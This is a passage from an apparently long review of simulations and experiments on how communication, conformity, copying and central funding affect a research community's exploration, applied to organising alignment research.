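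A split can arise even in a simpler model, where people repeatedly average their own opinion with those they hear but ignore any that are too far from their own. Suppose four people put the chance that a method works at 10, 20, 70 and 80 percent, and ignore anyone more than 20 percentage points away. The first two settle permanently on 15 percent and the others on 75 percent. If they had all listened to each other, they would have agreed on 45 percent. Zollman finds the same underlying process in several otherwise different models. People form groups, with high trust within each group and low trust between groups.

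Division has drawbacks even if the community recovers from it. In the simulations of *Ignorance in Social Networks* (2023), discounting good evidence delayed agreement on the right answer. *How the structure of scientific communities could affect the public uptake* (2025) cites experiments in which people believed scientific findings slightly less when they thought scientists disagreed.

### Copying colleagues as well as learning from them

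Researchers may also choose a method because their colleagues use it. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of Charles Maitland, a physician who oversaw a successful smallpox inoculation in Turkey in the early 1700s. He knew the procedure worked but hesitated to perform it in front of other British physicians.

In their model, researchers see their neighbours' data, as in Zollman's, but also prefer to do what their neighbours do:

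value of a method = estimated success rate + k × (neighbours using it − neighbours using the other method)

k measures how much researchers care about conforming. A researcher will use a less popular method only if its estimated advantage is greater than 2k times how many more neighbours use the popular one. If k is 0.1 and one more neighbour uses the old method than the new one, the new method has to look more than 20 percentage points better. In Weatherall and O'Connor's main simulations it was only 5 points better, so even a perfectly informed researcher would follow the majority. If k is 0.0005, a majority of nine to none can outweigh an advantage of at most 0.9 points.

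In randomly connected groups of ten, everyone ended up using the better method in 96 percent of runs when k was 0.0005, but in only 55 percent when k was 0.1. Public agreement also became a poor guide to private belief. When k was 1, everyone used the same method in 99 percent of runs, but everyone believed it was the better one in only about 16 percent.

Conformity did more damage when researchers had more methods to choose from. With k at 0.5, groups found the best of three methods 34 percent of the time, the best of four 25 percent, and the best of five 19 percent. These rates are about the same as picking at random. Groups with no desire to conform found the best of five more than 88 percent of the time. A field with many rival approaches therefore has more to lose from conformity than Zollman's two-method model suggests.

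Fewer links helped in this model, but for a different reason than in Zollman's. With k at 0.1, researchers in a cycle ended up with the better method in 87 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent in a wheel. In a cycle, a researcher on the border between two camps has one neighbour in each, so the pressures cancel out and the researcher follows the evidence. The researcher at the centre of a wheel influences everyone but is also under pressure from everyone. Agreement was least likely between two tightly connected groups with a single link between them. When the desire to conform was strong enough, the two groups settled on different methods in 25 to 50 percent of runs.

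In this model, the same links carry both data and social pressure, but a real organisation could separate them by circulating every result while protecting each team's freedom to choose its own approach. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest studying cases in which data and social pressure do not share the same links, but they did not simulate any.

They found one exception to the harm from conformity. If researchers in a complete network sometimes acted on their own beliefs regardless of their neighbours, a strong desire to conform could improve the group's choices. It stopped everyone from agreeing too quickly, and researchers with minority beliefs tested those beliefs often enough to inform the others. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on networks, describes a similar balance, in which groups do best when their network and their way of learning have opposing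 effects. For example, a well-connected group does better by copying the majority than by rushing to copy whoever is doing best.

Experiments with language models suggest that visible disagreement is not always enough to help a group. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (2026) compared groups in constant debate with groups that received temporary dissent. The results for GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, fitted the theory that temporary diversity helps and permanent diversity harms. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, temporary dissent helped only when the models revised their views as well as producing more varied answers.

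### Conditions for the effect

After reviewing these studies, Šešelja concludes that heavy communication could cause a community to abandon the better of two theories when the problem is difficult, nothing else keeps researchers working on both theories, and work on one theory reveals little about the other. Šešelja leaves open whether there are other conditions.

A problem is difficult in this sense if the rival approaches give similar results, if each experiment produces little data, or if few people are working on it. A misleading run of results is more likely when several of these conditions hold. Even then, the danger arises only if researchers quickly leave an approach that falls behind. A few stubborn or curious people, a rule against early rejection, or a funder willing to wait can keep such an approach going while everyone continues to share results. Researchers may also return to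 a neglected approach if they can discover its merits while working on another.

Limiting communication also has to be worth the delay, and the separated groups must eventually learn from each other. A community can count its members and measure the size of its experiments before deciding, but as Rosenstock and colleagues pointed out in their 2016 draft, it cannot know in advance how far apart the rival theories are, because the research is meant to find that out.

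## How copying the best current solution narrows a search

In the bandit models, a group goes wrong because chance results mislead it about two options. A group can also settle too early even when every result is accurate, if the problem has many possible solutions and people drop their own unfinished work to copy whoever is doing best. The solution they copy is the best found so far, but it may be a dead end, and the work they drop might have led to something better.

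### A problem with two peaks

Suppose a gardener growing beans has three yes-or-no choices: whether to sow early, whether to cover the plants, and whether to water them every day. The choices affect each other. Frost damages plants sown early without a cover. A cover keeps off the frost but also the rain, so covered plants need watering. Uncovered plants get enough rain, and extra water rots their roots.

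| Sow early | Cover | Water daily | Harvest (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 5 |
| No | No | Yes | 4 |
| No | Yes | No | 3 |
| Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 9 |

A gardener who does none of these things harvests 5 kg. Doing only one of them lowers the harvest to 4, 3 or 2 kg, depending on which. A gardener who tries one change a year and keeps only the improvements will therefore never harvest more than 5 kg, although doing all three would produce 9 kg.

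Researchers picture this kind of problem as a landscape. Each point is a method, its height is how well the method works, and a step changes one choice. The bean landscape has two peaks, at 5 and 9 kg, and any one step from either leads down. A rugged landscape has many peaks, and only some of them are high.

Now suppose a second gardener only covers the plants and harvests 3 kg. If the second gardener copies the first, both are stuck at 5 kg. But if the second gardener adds daily watering instead, the harvest rises to 7 kg, and early sowing then raises it to 9 kg. The first gardener can now copy the second and go straight from 5 kg to 9 kg. *Problem Solving and Search in Networks* (Lazer and Bernstein, 2012) describes how networks can help people in this way to reach solutions far from any they would probably find alone. Copying did harm in the first case only because the second gardener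 had not yet developed the weaker method.

Most simulations of such problems use the NK model, which comes from theoretical biology. N is the number of yes-or-no choices, so an N of 20 gives more than a million possible solutions. K sets how strongly the choices interact. When K is zero, there is a single peak, so improving one choice at a time always leads to the best solution. When K is at its maximum, a solution's score doesn't help predict the scores of similar solutions. Researchers mostly study values in between, where similar solutions tend to have similar scores but there are many peaks.

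### Learning too quickly from the organisation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, showed that an organisation can end up knowing less when its members quickly adopt its beliefs. His model consists of 30 separate true-or-false questions about the world, and correcting one answer always helps, whatever the other answers are. It therefore has no local peaks where a search can get stuck, unlike the rugged landscapes that later work often discusses alongside it.

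The simulated organisation has 50 members and a shared code, which stands for its official beliefs and usual practices. On each question, members start out equally likely to be right, wrong or undecided, and the code starts with no answer. In each round, members who disagree with the code on a question may switch to its answer. The code tends to move toward the majority view among members who have more right answers than it does. The model assumes that the organisation can identify these members, even though nobody checks answers against the world.

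The members and the code always end up agreeing, but they may agree on wrong answers. Once everyone has given up the right answer to a question, nobody can bring it back. March found that organisations ended up with more right answers when members were slow to adopt the code, and with by far the most when the code also changed quickly.

Suppose the code has a wrong answer and one member has the right one. If the member has a 90 percent chance of switching to the code's answer in each round, the chance that they still disagree with it after two rounds is 1 percent. With a 10 percent chance of switching in each round, the chance that they still disagree is 81 percent. The code can improve only by learning from members who disagree with it, so a member who learns slowly gives it more time to pick up the right answer.

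Members still have a reason to learn quickly, because the code is usually more accurate than the average member. March found that groups mixing fast and slow learners finished with more knowledge than uniform groups with the same average speed. Before everyone agreed, the slow learners contributed most of the gains from variety, but the fast learners benefited most. An organisation that lets its members choose how fast to learn may therefore have too few slow learners.

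Newcomers can also provide variety. When members learned quickly, replacing a moderate number of them improved the code. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but some brought right answers that the organisation had lost. When the world kept changing, an organisation with no newcomers eventually did no better than chance, while one that replaced about 10 percent of its members each round stayed moderately accurate. March warns that hiring people who already agree with the code would make newcomers much less useful. A national alignment project that recruited mainly from like-minded laboratories would have this problem.

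March also considered organisations competing to come first. Only average performance matters against a single rival, but an organisation gains more from being unpredictable when it has many rivals, because only an exceptional result wins. March inferred that several independent projects might do better in such a contest than one coordinated project, even if their average result was lower.

Similar arithmetic applies when a field needs only one success. Suppose a coordinated project has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem, while ten separate projects each have a 10 percent chance. The chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is about 65 percent, provided they fail for unrelated reasons. If they all rely on the same mistaken assumption, having ten of them helps very little.

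### Teams that are only partly separate

In 2007 David Lazer and Allan Friedman modeled copying on a rugged landscape. Each simulated person copied the best solution among the people they were linked to, if it was better than their own. Otherwise they changed one choice at random and kept the change if it helped. Wu (2023), in *Better than Best*, reports that groups with fewer links found better solutions but took longer. Wu reran the model with groups of 100 people and 20 choices, and also found that more connected groups using this rule ended up with much lower scores.

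This looks like the Zollman effect, but the larger experiments that Rosenstock and colleagues recommended would not help Lazer and Friedman's groups. Their members already know exactly how good each solution is, but not which of the weaker ones could lead to a higher peak.

Fang, Lee and Schilling (2006), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Complex Networks*, studied how separate the teams inside one organisation should be. They removed March's code and let people learn directly from contacts who were doing better. On each question, people had a 30 percent chance of adopting the majority view among those contacts. The 100 questions interacted because they were scored in blocks of five, and a block earned five points if all its answers were right and nothing if any was wrong.

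The simulated organisation had 280 people in the main description (1,000 in the appendix), divided into groups of seven with almost all links inside the groups. Fang and colleagues redirected some links at random to people in other groups. Long-run scores were highest when they redirected about 10 percent. With more links between groups, people learned faster but lost variety sooner and finished with lower scores. When everyone was linked to everyone else, the average score was about 36.7 out of 100, much lower than in the sparser networks.

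Completely separate groups did even worse, with an average score close to zero. The scoring explains much of this. At the start, a person has a one in three chance of being right on any question, so their chance of completing a given block is 1 in 243. In more than half of the groups, nobody completes a single block. People in the model learn only by copying, so a group with no successful member has nobody to learn from. Real teams can run their own experiments, so the model probably exaggerates the harm of keeping them apart.

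The 2010 version, *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation Through Structural Design*, reports that a moderate number of links between groups still gave the best final performance when the problem was simpler or more complex, when conditions changed, and when staff came and went.

One organisation could deliberately set up partly separate teams, so none of this inherently favours independent laboratories over a single project. But the teams would have to stay partly separate, and the option to merge in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal is close to a rule of copying the best current solution.

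### Choosing what to copy

Having fewer links between people improves a group's performance only under some copying rules. In *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) found that sparse networks did better when people copied the most successful member among their contacts, while well-connected networks did better when people copied the most common solution.

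Barkoczi and Galesic found that copying the most common solution in a small sample of other people worked best on complex tasks, while copying the most successful member worked best on simple ones. A likely reason is that a new solution spreads more slowly when people copy the most common one, because several people must hold it before others begin to copy it. Following the majority is not safe in general, though, since the desire to conform did great damage in Weatherall and O'Connor's model.

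Wu proposes a smaller change. People still copy only solutions better than their own, but they choose at random among the contacts with better solutions instead of always copying the best. Wu compared two communities with identical landscapes, networks and starting solutions, one following the "best" rule and the other the "better" rule. Wu varied how rugged the landscape was, how many links people had, and how often they copied, from every round to every fifth round, and ran each combination 1,000 times.

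The "best" community was ahead early on, but the "better" community finished with higher scores in more than 74 percent of all the combinations, including every one where people copied less often than every round. The "better" community also kept doing well as links were added, which suggests a way to preserve variety without restricting communication. Nobody has to accept a worse solution than the one they have, although they may improve less in a given round than they could have.

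Copying every round can remove the advantage. Suppose a community starts with three solutions, A, B and C, in increasing order of quality. Small changes to B lead to a better solution, D, and small changes to C lead to E, the best solution. Under the "best" rule, everyone moves to C and has time to find E. Under the "better" rule, the community splits between B and C. If the people working on B find D first, the others may abandon C for D before anyone reaches E. Less frequent copying gives both groups time to finish exploring.

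Mixed communities did better than those in which everyone followed the "best" rule, but worse than those in which everyone followed the "better" rule. In mixed communities, the people who followed the "best" rule scored higher at first and later shared the benefits of the others' exploration. As with March's slow learners, individuals have little reason to explore themselves. Wu suggests relying on people who enjoy trying odd ideas, or setting aside some funding for exploratory work.

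Pérez Velilla, Werling, Smaldino and colleagues (2024) argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many of these arrangements work by increasing transient diversity. They either widen the range of solutions a group considers or slow the spread of the leading one. Reluctance to change, errors in passing on ideas, and sparse networks can all have this effect.

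### When the best theory only looks best

In the landscape models, people always know which solution is ahead. Scientists, however, have to judge theories by the data they happen to have, and a theory can fit those data well without being right. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) included this difficulty in 2,301 simulations.

Each simulation had 20 to 200 scientists, who together ran 2,500 experiments on an artificial world with some regular patterns surrounded by noise. Each scientist's theory was a small neural network that predicted the results. Scientists exchanged data and sometimes copied parts of each other's theories. Louis and Dubova varied how strongly the scientists preferred to copy theories that looked successful. A theory's apparent success was how well it fitted the data its scientist had collected, and its actual success was how well it predicted new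 data from the part of the world it was meant to explain.

Scientists overrated their theories even when they never learned from each other, and the gap between apparent and actual success was much wider in more complex worlds. A stronger preference for theories that looked successful widened the gap further and made the scientists' predictions more alike. This preference had almost no effect on the average actual quality of the theories (a correlation of −0.05), but it was associated with better results among the worst quarter of theories (0.36) and worse results among the best quarter (−0.57). Scientists with poor theories gained by copying better ones, but the community explored too little to find the very best theories.

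A strong preference for copying success increased error even in communities that were good at recognising quality, where the most influential scientists tended to have the better theories. The best quarter had a typical error of about 88 in these communities, compared with 68 in communities without that preference.

Louis and Dubova then used a program to search for the settings that made theories appear most successful. The settings it found combined a strong preference for copying success with theories flexible enough to fit noise as well as real patterns. Compared with randomly chosen settings, they ranked at the 81st percentile for apparent success but the 32nd for actual success. A project that judged its teams by a flawed measure of progress could make the same mistake, and the risk would be greater if every team used the same measure.

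The simulations leave out much of what scientists do. All the scientists in a run have the same preferences, so the results don't cover mixed communities like Wu's. Each scientist holds one theory at a time and learns only by fitting data. Louis and Dubova accept that their findings may not apply much to real science, because the results depend heavily on how the world is structured and how scientists build theories, and nobody knows either precisely.

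If the results did carry over to alignment, whether copying helped would depend on how people used the research. Copying success would be harmful if everyone could adopt the best method as soon as somebody found it, because fewer excellent methods would turn up. It could help if each company relied on its own method and a single bad one could cause a disaster, because copying improves the worst methods.

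## What experiments with groups of people found

Simulated researchers copy each other by a fixed rule, but real people can copy selectively, combine several ideas or ignore everyone else. Experimenters have therefore given groups problems to solve while controlling how much members see of each other's work. Several found that people who saw more of each other's work tried fewer different solutions. Their best solution was often worse as a result, but in the longest experiment it was much better.

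### Early tests of the simulations

In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) asked people to guess numbers with hidden scores. After each round, people saw their own score and their network neighbours' guesses and scores. They tended to settle on similar guesses even when a different one would have scored just as well. Networks with local clusters did better on problems that needed wide exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less. This broadly agreed with the simulations.

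*Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) found, by contrast, that groups did better in networks that spread information faster, as Barkoczi and Galesic note. Groups of 16 people, each connected in one of eight networks, played an online game in which they searched a hidden map for the best place to drill for oil. The result is surprising because the map had several peaks, which should have given less connected groups an advantage.

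Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, suggest a reason. Players could drill anywhere on the map at any time, so a group stuck on a minor peak could escape as soon as one player tried a distant spot. But in many real problems, people can't reach the best solutions until they have made other discoveries.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, had people follow rules much closer to those of Lazer and Friedman's simulation. They recruited 180 people with training in statistics and ran eight trials, each with two groups that had the same problem and the same starting points. The groups had 10 members in seven of the trials and 20 in the other. Members chose which of 14 variables to include in a model that predicted, for example, a company's weekly sales, so there were 16,384 possible models.

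In each of 15 rounds, people could add or remove one variable, or copy someone else's whole model. In the fully connected group, everyone saw the four best models from the rest of the group. In the other group, people formed a ring and saw only the models of their four nearest neighbours.

After the first round, the average model was 69 percent better in the fully connected groups than in the rings, because 64 percent of members in the fully connected groups had immediately copied the best model available. By the end, the rings had a better average model and a better top model in all eight trials. If the network made no difference, one type of group would win all eight trials less than 1 percent of the time. In four trials, the rings found the best possible model, which the fully connected groups never found. People explored equally often in both types of group, but the rings found 36 percent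 more distinct models because their members were searching in different places.

Like simulated people, the participants couldn't accept a temporary loss to reach a better model later, because the software restored the earlier version whenever a change made a model worse. The experiment is therefore good evidence about people who have to improve at every step, but weaker evidence about researchers who are free to pursue something that doesn't work yet. Brackbill and Centola compare the first group to people in fields where established standards discourage risky attempts.

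### Combining separate discoveries

Unlike these tasks, a game designed by Derex and Boyd let people build a new solution from parts of two old ones. In the game, 144 students in Montpellier tried to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by mixing three ingredients at a time, starting with a stock of six. The best mixtures produced new ingredients, which made better mixtures possible. These discoveries formed two separate lines, A and B. After the third new ingredient on either line, players could make further discoveries only by combining the two lines.

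The students played in groups of six for 72 turns, with 12 groups in each of two conditions. In fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone's mixtures and scores after each turn. Partly connected groups were split into three pairs, and for the first 36 turns people saw only their partner's results. After that, each person visited another pair once, for three turns, then returned.

Half of the fully connected groups reached the third ingredient on line A and a third reached it on line B, but none reached it on both lines. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups reached it on both, and all seven then combined the lines.

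The fully connected groups scored higher at first. But players usually adopted a new ingredient within two turns of its discovery, so the whole group soon committed to one line. From then on, the early steps of the other line scored worse than what the group already had, so players had no reason to try them. These groups produced their best remedy after 35 turns on average, less than halfway through the game.

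Keeping the pairs apart did not guarantee variety. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all the pairs followed the same line, so they had nothing to combine when they met. Chance would produce about this many, since three coin tosses all come out the same a quarter of the time. A director could have prevented it by assigning the pairs to different lines, but only if the director already knew that there were two lines.

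Derex and Boyd built the game so that nobody could get far without combining the lines. It shows how much early sharing can hinder progress in such a case, but not how common such cases are. Copying in the game also took no effort. They expect small isolated groups outside the laboratory to lose skills and innovate more slowly, so the best arrangement is probably somewhere between isolation and full contact.

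### Contact in every third round

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) tested whether alternating between contact and isolation could give people the benefits of both. Participants looked for the shortest round trip through 25 cities on a map, known as the travelling salesperson problem. The problem has a rugged landscape because changing one leg of a route means changing at least one other.

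People worked in anonymous groups of three, and each person had 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds to improve their route. Members of some groups saw each other's latest routes in every round, some in every third round, and some never.

| Contact | Trials in which the group found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Average quality of all routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3 percent | 21.4 | High |
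| Every third round | 48.3 percent | 27.5 | About as high |
| None | 44.1 percent | 30.5 | Lower |

Groups with intermittent contact found the shortest route significantly more often than groups with constant contact, after Bernstein and colleagues adjusted for differences between maps and players. They did not find it significantly more often than isolated groups did, but their routes were shorter on average. The isolated groups' best routes were also clearly shorter than those of groups with constant contact.

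Groups in constant contact often came close to the answer but then rarely improved further. Bernstein and colleagues counted how often a player had found 22 or 23 of the shortest route's 25 legs before anyone in the group had found the whole route. With constant contact, this happened in 18.5 percent of rounds, but players in that position improved their route only 2.9 percent of the time. With intermittent contact, players came this close in 10.6 percent of rounds, but improved their route from there 8.9 percent of the time.

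Intermittent contact helped even the player who was ahead, because worse routes often contained good stretches that the leader's route lacked. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes the other members' solutions as a resource for the leader. Members in constant contact soon copied one another, which left the leader little to borrow, while in isolated groups the leader never saw the many useful parts of the others' solutions.

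The advantage of intermittent contact disappeared in a second set of trials, in which players could reload their own best earlier route with one click. All the groups then tried 20 to 30 percent fewer different routes, and their average routes improved. They found the shortest route at almost the same rate whether contact was constant (39.1 percent), intermittent (39.3 percent) or absent (38.1 percent). Researchers keep records of their best work, so intermittent contact may help them less than the first set of trials suggests.

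Bernstein and colleagues also expect the benefit to depend on the task. Exploring more doesn't help much on simple problems. If even very similar solutions to a problem differ greatly in quality, borrowing part of someone else's solution won't help either.

### Sharing code during a contest

In the experiments described so far, people spent minutes on puzzles. But for *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) ran a two-week contest on a problem from Harvard Medical School. Contestants wrote programs to compare and label genetic sequences. An automatic test scored each program's speed and accuracy on 100,000 sequences.

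The contest took place on TopCoder, a platform for programming competitions, and attracted 733 members from 69 countries. A little under half were professionals and the rest were students. Boudreau and Lakhani divided them at random into three groups of about 244, balanced for skill. In the closed group, people saw each other's scores and rankings but couldn't see each other's code until the contest was over. In the open group, everyone could read every program as soon as its author submitted it for testing. The third group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

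Each group competed for $1,000 a week. In the closed group, the people who wrote the five best programs won all of it. In the open group, the winners got half, and the other half went to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| Result | Closed | Closed, then open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
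| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Fewer people took part in the open group than in the closed group, and they reported working fewer hours, an average of 10.0 compared with 14.1. Boudreau and Lakhani attribute this to weaker incentives, since rivals could use a contestant's best ideas before the contestant had won anything. The number of programs may exaggerate the drop in effort, because people in the open group could also learn by reading other people's programs. Of the group's 33 active members, 30 did so, reading an average of 34 programs each.

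To measure variety, three specialists identified ten basic techniques in the programs and counted each distinct combination as an approach. The open group tried 30 percent fewer approaches than the closed group, probably in part because it submitted less than a third as many programs. It tried more approaches per program, about one for every five programs compared with one for every twelve in the closed group. But that comparison favours the open group, because new approaches become harder to find as the number of programs grows.

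Boudreau and Lakhani therefore looked for other signs of convergence. People in the open group tried slightly fewer approaches each (1.67 on average, compared with 1.96). Their programs were also more concentrated, equivalent to an even spread across about seven approaches instead of ten. And every program in the open group used an approach that ranked in the top half of those in the experiment, based on the highest score anyone achieved with it. The open group's own high scores raised the ranking of the approaches it used, so this last result is partly circular. Together, these results suggest that sharing narrowed the search, but it's hard to tell how much of that came from copying and how much from lower effort.

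The open group searched more narrowly but still produced the best program. Most of its contestants' scores rose together and stayed close to the leader's, while scores in the closed group rose and fell independently. Not everyone in the open group benefited, since its median score was no higher than the closed group's.

Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalising from the open group's higher scores. To keep the groups large, they ran each condition only once, so one exceptional programmer or a lucky early idea could have affected the outcome. A fluke is less likely because the third group's participation, variety and best score all fell between those of the other two. The open and closed groups also had different prize rules, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of seeing other people's code from those of sharing the prize with them.

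Sharing could still be a bad choice for a different problem. Boudreau and Lakhani suggest sharing during the work when people already know which approach is best, and waiting until the end when the problem needs wide experimentation. The Innovation Growth Lab similarly advises sharing early if an effective solution already exists and late if none does. This would favour late sharing in alignment research, where nobody knows which approach will work. But the contest involved only one problem, so the advice rests on theory rather than a comparison between problems.

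### Why the results conflict

The experiments differ in how easily people could abandon a mediocre solution. Mason and Watts's players could drill anywhere, and their groups benefited from more contact. Brackbill and Centola's participants could lose a turn on a bad step but could not make their model worse, and their groups did better with less contact. But the freedom to try anything doesn't ensure that a group explores enough. Bernstein and colleagues let people draw any route in every round, and those in constant contact still explored too little.

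How soon a discovery becomes useful to other people also matters. In Derex and Boyd's game, the two lines were valuable together only after someone had developed both, and sharing stopped people from developing the second. In Boudreau and Lakhani's contest, programmers could probably add a good technique from someone else's program to their own the same day. They could also read the code and work out why it was fast, whereas participants in most of the laboratory experiments saw only solutions and their scores. These differences may explain why early sharing prevented useful combinations in the game and seems to have encouraged them in the contest, but nobody has tested this by varying them within a single experiment.

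The experiments disagree partly because of what they measured. In the route-finding task, isolated groups' best routes were better than those of groups in constant contact, but their average routes were worse, so the averages alone would suggest that constant contact was better. The timing of the measurement also matters. Brackbill and Centola's fully connected groups had the better average after one round but the worse average after fifteen. In Boudreau and Lakhani's contest, sharing greatly raised the best score and left the median about the same, which does not fit the pattern of sharing helping the average at the expense of the best.

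How people copy each other may also matter, since it determined which networks did better in Barkoczi and Galesic's simulations. Brackbill and Centola think the earlier experiments did not clearly separate a solution's popularity from its quality. Participants may have copied an answer because it was common, while the experimenters meant to study how people copy answers that score well.

The direction in which information travels could also matter. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration:exploitation problems* reports that centralized communication helped groups solve problems when links carried information both ways, but found no benefit when links were one-way and most people followed a small core. This suggests that a consolidated project's central office should hear from its teams as well as send them results.

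### When to start sharing

Several of these experiments had people work separately before making contact, and this usually worked well. Intermittent contact gave Bernstein and colleagues' groups good average routes without making them worse at finding the best one. Derex and Boyd's pairs worked apart for half the game, then exchanged visits, and were the only players to combine the two lines. In the programming contest, the group that opened after a week kept most of the closed group's participation and variety. It also had the highest median score of the three groups, though its best program was well behind the open group's.

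*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) found in simulations that groups did well on both their best and their average solution when they collaborated in the early rounds and copied each other only later. With even one round of collaboration before copying, fully connected groups did better on both measures than groups connected in a line. This suggests that people can communicate from the start without narrowing their search, as long as they develop ideas together first and put off copying whoever is ahead.

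A single project could schedule sharing this way more easily than independent laboratories, because it could set dates for all its teams to exchange results. The regular meetings in Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal might work like Bernstein and colleagues' third rounds if the teams didn't follow each other's results between meetings and had enough time to develop something different. Brackbill and Centola suggest less frequent meetings and smaller working groups for organisations that can't reward people for holding unusual or even inferior solutions.

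The experiments give little guidance on how long the teams should work apart. Bernstein and colleagues tested only one interval, and they list how the best interval depends on a problem's complexity as an open question. Participants in that study worked alone for two or three minutes at a time, and even the contestants who later saw each other's code had worked separately for only a week.

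## Who chooses which approaches get funded

In the models and experiments described so far, people chose for themselves what to work on. Under central allocation, one body would choose for them, and it could widen or narrow the range of research even if they kept sharing results as before. It could assign people to an approach that none of them would have chosen, or end an approach everywhere by refusing to fund it.

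### Dividing researchers between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher imagined a ruler who assigns scientists to projects. In one example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that X-rays give any one chemist the better chance, so all the chemists use them. If only guesswork can succeed, they never find the answer.

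A planner would ask how much each method gains from one more person. Kitcher gives each method a ceiling, which is its chance of success with unlimited staff, and a number k for how quickly it approaches that ceiling as people join:

chance of success = ceiling × (1 − e^(−k × number of researchers))

If k is 0.05, each new researcher closes about 5 percent of the gap that remains, so the early ones add the most. Suppose there are 100 researchers, and the ceilings are 50 percent for X-rays and 25 percent for guesswork. With everyone on X-rays, the chance of an answer is about 50 percent. The best division puts 57 people on X-rays and 43 on guesswork, which raises the chance to 69 percent. (Kitcher assumes that at most one method can work, so the two chances simply add up.)

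If the ceilings stay the same but there are only a dozen researchers, all of them should use X-rays, because even the twelfth adds more there than as the first person on guesswork. The planner should split the group only if k times the number of researchers is greater than the natural logarithm of the ratio of the better ceiling to the worse one. Splitting makes more sense when there are many researchers, when each makes a difference quickly, or when the methods have similar ceilings.

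Urgency can count against splitting researchers between theories. Kitcher also considers two rival theories, one of which is true. Suppose that assigning every researcher to the true theory is worth 1 and assigning them all to the false one is worth −1. Splitting them is worth 0.5 if it settles which theory is true and 0 if it doesn't. It has a 60 percent chance of settling this, so its expected value is 0.3. The planner should split the researchers if the favourite has a 55 percent chance of being true, because assigning everyone to it has an expected value of only 0.1, but not if it has a 70 percent chance, which raises that value to 0.4.

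Kitcher thinks science has benefited from people who chose to work on theories that looked wrong. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysical calculations seemed to show that no force could move continents. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway. Du Toit believed in the theory, but a planner would not need believers, because it could pay people to work on a theory they considered less likely.

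### What competition for credit can do

Scientists who want credit may divide themselves among methods without a planner. Suppose Kitcher's chemists compete for a prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. If a method succeeds, each person using it has a better chance of winning when fewer people use it. With the numbers above, the community settles at about 72 people on X-rays and 28 on guesswork, with a 67 percent chance of finding an answer. Selfish chemists do almost as well as the planner, and much better than chemists who all use the method most likely to be right.

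Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, offered a similar explanation for the custom of giving all the credit to whoever succeeds first. He argued that the custom suits problems for which a second success adds little, because it directs effort to the programmes where that effort does society the most good.

Competition for credit works less well if a method needs many people before it shows any promise. Kitcher's second formula describes this case:

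share of the method's potential achieved = 3x² − 2x³

Suppose a method needs 60 researchers to achieve its full potential, 30 would achieve half of that potential, and one alone would achieve less than a thousandth. Nobody gains by being the first to switch to it, so everyone may stay on the popular method even though a split would be better. Kitcher's remedy was a laboratory director who could move a whole group at once. A central body could do the same on a larger scale.

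To divide themselves well between projects, researchers also need to know what everyone else is working on. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 researchers choosing between two projects with the same maximum chance of success, one of which needed more people to reach it. Each researcher's reward depended on how much they added to their project's chance of success. When researchers could see what everyone was working on, they divided themselves well. When they could see only about a third of their colleagues, most chose the easier project. When they could see fewer than about one in eight, nobody worked on the harder one.

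Researchers crowded onto the easier project because those who couldn't see most of the people on it overestimated what they would add. Muldoon and Weisberg expect the custom of rewarding only the first success to make this worse. They also found smaller errors when researchers disagreed about how hard the projects were. With 500 researchers, between 1 and 12 percent ended up on the wrong project, depending on how much the researchers disagreed and how different the projects were.

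A central body that tracked every team could correct this kind of crowding, but independent laboratories could also correct some of it by publishing lists of who is working on what. These lists would show which approaches were short of people without revealing early results, so they need not cause the premature convergence that Zollman found.

Muldoon and Weisberg raise a more basic objection to these models, which also applies to planners. They argue that a method's assumptions are either right or wrong, so a figure such as a 25 percent chance of success can only be somebody's estimate. Ten laboratories estimating separately may make different mistakes, but if a central body estimates for them, any mistake affects all ten.

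### The case for a central funder

Even with good information, individuals may take too few risks. Kummerfeld and Zollman used simulations to challenge the idea that scientists do best when left alone. In some situations, the community did better when someone encouraged unpopular and risky work.

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* gives another reason for scientists' caution. Outsiders can't easily see how much risk a scientist took or how hard they worked, so they can't reward either directly. A planner with full control over prestige could encourage risk-taking by giving more prestige for breakthroughs and less for small advances, but science as a whole has no such planner. The director of a national project would control promotions and computing power, which might partly serve the same purpose, but wouldn't control researchers' reputations outside the project.

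A funder can also preserve variety without hiding any results, by giving most of its money to the leading approaches and a smaller amount to the rest. A few laboratories can specialise in the unpopular approaches, so individual researchers don't have to keep switching. The funder can spend more on exploration when a wrong answer would do serious harm, and less when the field needs an adequate answer soon.

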